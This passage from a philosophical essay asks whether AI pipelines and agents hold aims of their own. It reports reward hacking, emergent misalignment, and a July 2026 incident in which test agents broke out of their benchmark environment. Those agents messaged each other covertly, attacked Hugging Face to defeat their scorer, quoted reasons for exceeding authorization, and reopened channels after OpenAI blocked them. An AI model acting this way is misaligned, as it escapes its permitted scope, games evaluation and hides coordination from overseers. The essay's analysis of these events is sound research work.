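The pipeline closes every ticket without investigating. It intends to close them, because leaving a ticket alone would be just as good if the ticket were sure to close anyway. It also intends to avoid the cost of investigating. But it doesn't intend customers' problems to stay unsolved, because guaranteeing that wouldn't make it more attractive to leave a ticket alone or to investigate it. The unsolved problems are a side effect, like the loss of Alice's car.

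It may be that neither the pipeline nor the developer intends this result. She may have chosen this score because closed tickets are easy to count, and assumed that a closed ticket meant a satisfied customer. Her general intention that the pipeline close tickets covers these closures, but not as closures that leave the problem unsolved. She was still careless if she never checked what happened to the customers.

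A small change makes the pipeline intend that the problem stay unsolved. Suppose half of the customers with unsolved problems write in again, and the pipeline gets another point for closing the new ticket. Ignoring any further returns, closing without investigating is now worth 1.5 on average, and investigating is still worth 0.7. Investigating would be worth 1.2 if it left the problem unsolved, and 1 if it solved the problem but carried no penalty. Only both changes together bring it up to 1.5. Like the donor, the pipeline has two reasons that count only in combination, which are that it avoids the penalty and that the problem stays unsolved. This assumes that repeat tickets influence its choices, for instance because training rewarded closing them. The developer wants what she wanted before and has never thought about repeat tickets.

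She could also give the pipeline an aim she would approve of. Suppose it lost the point it earned for closing a ticket whenever the customer reopened that ticket. If customers reopened half of the unsolved tickets, closing one without investigating would be worth only 0.5 points on average. The pipeline would then investigate in order to solve the problem.

### Applying the test from outside

Nobody can read a language model's values off a table like this one. For such cases, Ward and colleagues propose a behavioural version, in which the experimenter fixes the outcome and sees whether the system acts differently.

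They apply it to an agent that other researchers had trained to play a video game in which the player runs right, avoids enemies and collects a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right of the level. When the researchers put the coin in front of the agent, the agent ran on to the end of the level. Its developers wanted it to collect coins, but the aim of getting the coin did not fully explain its behavior. A second agent, trained with coins in many different places, stopped heading for the end once a coin was in front of it.

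The same method gives some plausible results for GPT-4, an OpenAI language model from 2023. When it was told to get a user to say "banana", it hinted at yellow fruit. It stopped when the user mentioned a banana but continued when the user mentioned an apple.

The test gives a stranger result for another request. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. But an attempt to guarantee one outcome can also change other things. GPT-4 may not have connected the instructions with C-4 until the user named it, or the name may have made it give more weight to avoiding harm.

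The definition also covers only one decision-maker, so to apply it to a pipeline with a planner, a worker and a checker, we have to treat the pipeline as one agent or test each of them separately. Even if we find only what Velasquez calls as-if intentions, a defender of the reduction has to match them with something a person was aiming at.

### Why groups of agents fail

Many pipelines fail before they can efficiently achieve even the wrong aim. Cemri and colleagues (2025) studied these failures using a dataset that *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes as more than 1,600 annotated runs from seven popular frameworks for building such systems. They sorted the failures into fourteen kinds, in three groups: faults in the system's design, faults between agents, and faults in checking the result. According to *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025), an earlier version of the study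 used human experts to examine five frameworks on 150 tasks. The totals that *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) reports for the later set of 1,642 runs rely on a language model's labels.

The three groups are not a reliable guide to who is at fault, because the design group includes failures by agents as well as by the developer. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) applies the same categories to failures in its own agents' runs and puts 44.2 per cent under system design, 32.3 per cent under faults between agents and 23.5 per cent under checking. But 11.8 percentage points of the design group are cases in which the developer explicitly gave the right instructions and an agent ignored them. Without those cases, design faults and faults between agents are about equally common.

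Faults between agents are no easier to sort. One kind in that group, at 6.8 per cent, is an agent going ahead with an ambiguous task instead of asking what it means. We could blame the agent for not asking or the developer for the ambiguity. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows a failure to have several labels, because several causes can interact. *The Ineliminable Anchor* points out that accidents can happen even when every part of a system works as its designer intended. A developer who tests the planner, the worker and the checker separately may therefore find nothing wrong with any of them.

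The developers wanted the pipelines to do the tasks, so in that sense nobody intended these failures. Whether the developers should have foreseen them depends partly on when they were working. Since 2025, developers have been able to look up the fourteen kinds of failure and test for them. They may soon be able to predict failures as well. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examines pipelines that estimate probabilities and suggests that one could predict a pipeline's likely failures from its specification alone. In one case, agents that criticized each other's views abandoned a minority view that was correct. In another, the later stages gave a confident estimate without checking whether the earlier stages had found any real evidence. The evidence that such failures can be predicted comes from a few case studies, but if this holds up, developers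 who release such pipelines without checks will look more negligent than unlucky.

Cemri and colleagues compare agent pipelines with human organizations. In a passage that *The Six Sigma Agent* quotes, they warn that "even organizations of sophisticated individuals can fail catastrophically if the organization structure is flawed". This supports the comparison between pipelines and companies but does little to show that pipelines have aims of their own. If a committee loses its minutes and approves the wrong budget, it has failed at its task, and we don't need to suppose that it was secretly pursuing another one.

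### Narrow training with broad effects

A second body of research concerns the models inside a pipeline. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on the narrow task of writing code with security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, although nobody had trained them to give those answers. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

A developer could cause something similar without meaning to. Suppose she wants the worker in the heating pipeline to write firmer emails, so she trains it on thousands of letters from an aggressive debt collector. The worker might also become less honest in its reports to the checker, although none of the letters was about reports. The developer would then have caused a new disposition while thinking only about the tone of emails.

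Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, studied what determines how far the effect spreads, since a model may answer some questions badly and others well. They found that activations (the numbers a model computes internally as it reads a prompt) from before the narrow training could predict, question by question, how well aligned the model's answers would be afterwards. The training also shifted the activations for unrelated questions in ways that partly resembled the shifts for the training examples.

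These results change what we can fairly expect of developers. The first people to see the effect could hardly have foreseen it. A developer who does the same kind of training now has a published warning and may be able to tell in advance which questions to test. If she releases the model without testing it at all, she has been careless about the harmful answers, even if she couldn't have listed them beforehand.

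Zhang and colleagues also tried different learning schedules, which control how much the model changes at each stage of training. They found no strong case of a model that learned the narrow task equally well and was better aligned in general. So a developer who notices the problem may not be able to fix it just by training in smaller steps.

The follow-up experiments also complicate the claim that nobody wanted the result. Researchers who study emergent misalignment produce it on purpose. They would have less reason to train a model if it were sure to be misaligned anyway, so by the test above they intend the misalignment. A company could train an identical model on the same data without intending it, so we can't tell from the model's answers alone whether the people who trained it intended the result.

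They don't show that the model has an aim either. A model that recommends something dangerous may be trying to cause harm, or it may be producing the sort of answer that now seems likely to come next. To tell which, someone would have to specify the harmful outcome in advance and see whether the model still worked towards it.

### Agents that broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was the model provider, developer, deployer and user, so we don't have to divide the people's aims among several companies as we did with the heating pipeline.

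The agents were working on a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which a model has to use a specified security flaw to capture a "flag", a piece of data that proves it succeeded. The instructions told them to use only that flaw. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI calls their actions unintended and a by-product of trying to solve the tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) also describes the actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

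OpenAI meant each agent to work alone. But about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another, and about 700 joined the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems. Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI examining more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning.

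The agents soon had something like a CID structure. One of them gave out hundreds of assignments, and 9 of 30 agents in a random sample had received work that came from it directly or through others. The agents also had rules about who had authority. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access, and it asked the others to consent or veto. Another vetoed the email as social engineering, and the first seems to have dropped the idea. The objection to French assumes that people wrote the rules of the decision structure, which is false here because no person set up these roles or rules.

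OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and it thinks the habit spread from there to improvised channels. This training doesn't mean its researchers indirectly wrote the rules, just as a business school that teaches its students to form committees doesn't design the committees they later form.

### What the agents were after

The transcripts give unusually direct evidence about reasons. METR had AI systems classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour, allowing each agent several motives. Of these agents, 97 wanted access to the program that scored their tests or information about it, 89 wanted solutions or other agents' records, and 21 wanted to help the other agents. Information about the scorer, or access to its code, was the main motive for about 60 per cent. ("Wanted" here describes what the agents wrote in their reasoning,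 whatever we think about their minds.)

The agents were interested in the scorer because many of their tasks were impossible. They had quickly worked out how to produce a correct flag without using the specified flaw, but they believed the scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify them for it. They attacked a company partly to learn how to defeat this check. OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the flag.

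This matters for the test because an agent's intentions depend on its beliefs. A person who breaks into an office to steal a file intends to get the file even if, unknown to him, someone shredded it last week. If the agents had been sure of getting the information without the break-in, most of them would have lost their main reason to break in. So the test suggests that they intended to get information about the scorer and broke in as a means of getting it.

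Transcripts show that some agents recognized they were exceeding their authorization. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another noted that the attack was outside the intended scope but continued anyway, writing, "However task impossible, peers doing it." At least one refused to take part because it judged the activity malicious. The transcripts contradict an early account in Fortune (2026), which suggested in July that the agents didn't understand what they were doing and might not even have considered it cheating.

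OpenAI puts more emphasis on the agents' search for solutions to steal, and METR on their interest in the scorer. The classification is consistent with both accounts, since most of the agents expressed both interests. It is also rough. METR says that it had no time to check the results carefully and that the AI systems it used to produce them made mistakes. Those systems ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. But OpenAI's staff wanted the agents to pursue neither aim, so a different split between the two wouldn't help anyone trace them to the staff.

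Some agents seem to have had aims beyond passing their own tests. Several volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail, so that others could learn from the result. One wrote, "We should obey collective." But volunteers often believed that the scorer would disqualify them anyway, so they sometimes gave up little by volunteering, which makes their offers weaker evidence of loyalty to the group.

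The group's aim mostly matched its members' aims, unlike in the vote on electrocution, where a procedure led the group to a decision that every member opposed. We can reduce the group's aim to the agents' aims, but that doesn't help a critic of French who wants to reduce it to people's aims.

### What OpenAI's staff could have foreseen

Nothing in either report suggests that anyone at OpenAI intended the break-in. Several people had seen parts of what led up to it:

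- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and getting internet access that the rules did not allow.
- On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were leaving each other messages, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it.
- On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service. OpenAI took it offline, made changes and resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

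According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not understand the significance of the agents' messages to each other at the time. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice and act on several warnings. OpenAI says that, in hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response.

The staff could have foreseen that agents would communicate and get out of their test environment, because some staff had watched it happen before. They seem to have been negligent in letting it happen again, though a court might want to know more about what each person had heard. An attack on Hugging Face in particular was harder to predict. The records show that agents had used other people's Hugging Face credentials in May, but OpenAI doesn't say that anyone noticed at the time.

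The knowledge was spread out, as it was among the three engineers who each knew one fact about the cargo door. But the June responders had most of the information in front of them, so Garrett would find it much easier to identify people who should have acted.

When OpenAI reviewed its training records, it found that agents had earned rewards for cheating. One agent, which had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, found a way to access the original, copied it and received a reward. Over one training run, agents increasingly probed off-limits parts of their environment. The researchers wanted agents that could solve hard tasks, but like the developer who counted closed tickets, they sometimes rewarded something else. Rewards for cheating are a familiar problem in the field, so the researchers could have foreseen this kind of result, though not where it would lead.

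### Design fault or new intender?

A defender of the reduction can reply to all of this evidence that when a pipeline does something nobody wanted, its designers made a mistake. If a navigation app sends lorries down a lane too narrow for them, we look for an error in the map rather than conclude that the app intended to send them there.

Good evidence supports this reply. The ticket pipeline would have solved problems if it had been scored differently. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, and those 198 included 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. In later experiments, agents were over a hundred times less likely to attack systems outside their task when OpenAI gave them the software and instructions from its ordinary products. Those results are preliminary, but they suggest that choices by OpenAI's staff made a large difference.

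They show that people could have prevented the attack, but not that anyone intended it. A mistake is usually evidence that someone did not intend the result. A product can also have an aim even if its design was faulty. If parents make the mistake of praising a child only for winning, he may grow up to cheat because he wants to win. Similarly, badly designed training produced the game-playing agent that ignored its coin and headed for the end of the level. A defender who denies that software has aims would have to accept that nobody intended the break-in, and so give up the reduction.

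### Evidence that would decide between them

If a result was a person's aim, we should be able to find that person. The most useful evidence would be what people did when they learned of the result. Suppose the support pipeline's developer saw that customers kept coming back, realized that this raised the score, and left the score alone because she wanted a better figure to show her clients. She would then have adopted the aim. Internal messages and test results could show this. If she had instead fixed the score the same day, that would be good evidence against it.

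METR has called for investigations into the causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder, METR's questions include whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour and whether the behaviour appeared suddenly. METR's own investigation did not cover the training. Answers would help us decide who was negligent and how to prevent another attack. They would also show where the agents' aims came from, but as with the garage rule, that wouldn't settle whose aims they were by July.

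If a result was only a malfunction, it shouldn't persist after designers try to block it. Most of the failures that Cemri and colleagues classified seem to be malfunctions in this sense, since a checker that approves bad work doesn't look for new ways to approve it. The Hugging Face agents behaved differently. OpenAI erased the earlier message board on 6 July and closed the routes it knew about, but within two days agents in a new round of tests had found another way to communicate. One could still object that these were different runs, each merely repeating a habit from training.

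A more direct experiment would put similar agents in the same situation and tell them truthfully how the scorer works. If they stopped the attack, this would support the view that they had wanted the information. If they continued, we would have to look for another aim. METR couldn't try this on the main model because OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident. Even if METR had had access, the C-4 example suggests that a message about the scorer might also remind the agents of the rules, and they might stop for that reason.

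Researchers could also correct the supposed fault and see whether agents still break out. If agents broke out only when their tasks were impossible, the defender's description of the attack as a design fault would look fairly complete. OpenAI's figures already suggest some exceptions, since models had solved 7 per cent of the tasks on the message board at least once. If agents with solvable tasks, accurate information about the scorer and clear instructions still worked together to get round their limits, it would be much harder to attribute their behaviour to a mistake in the test.
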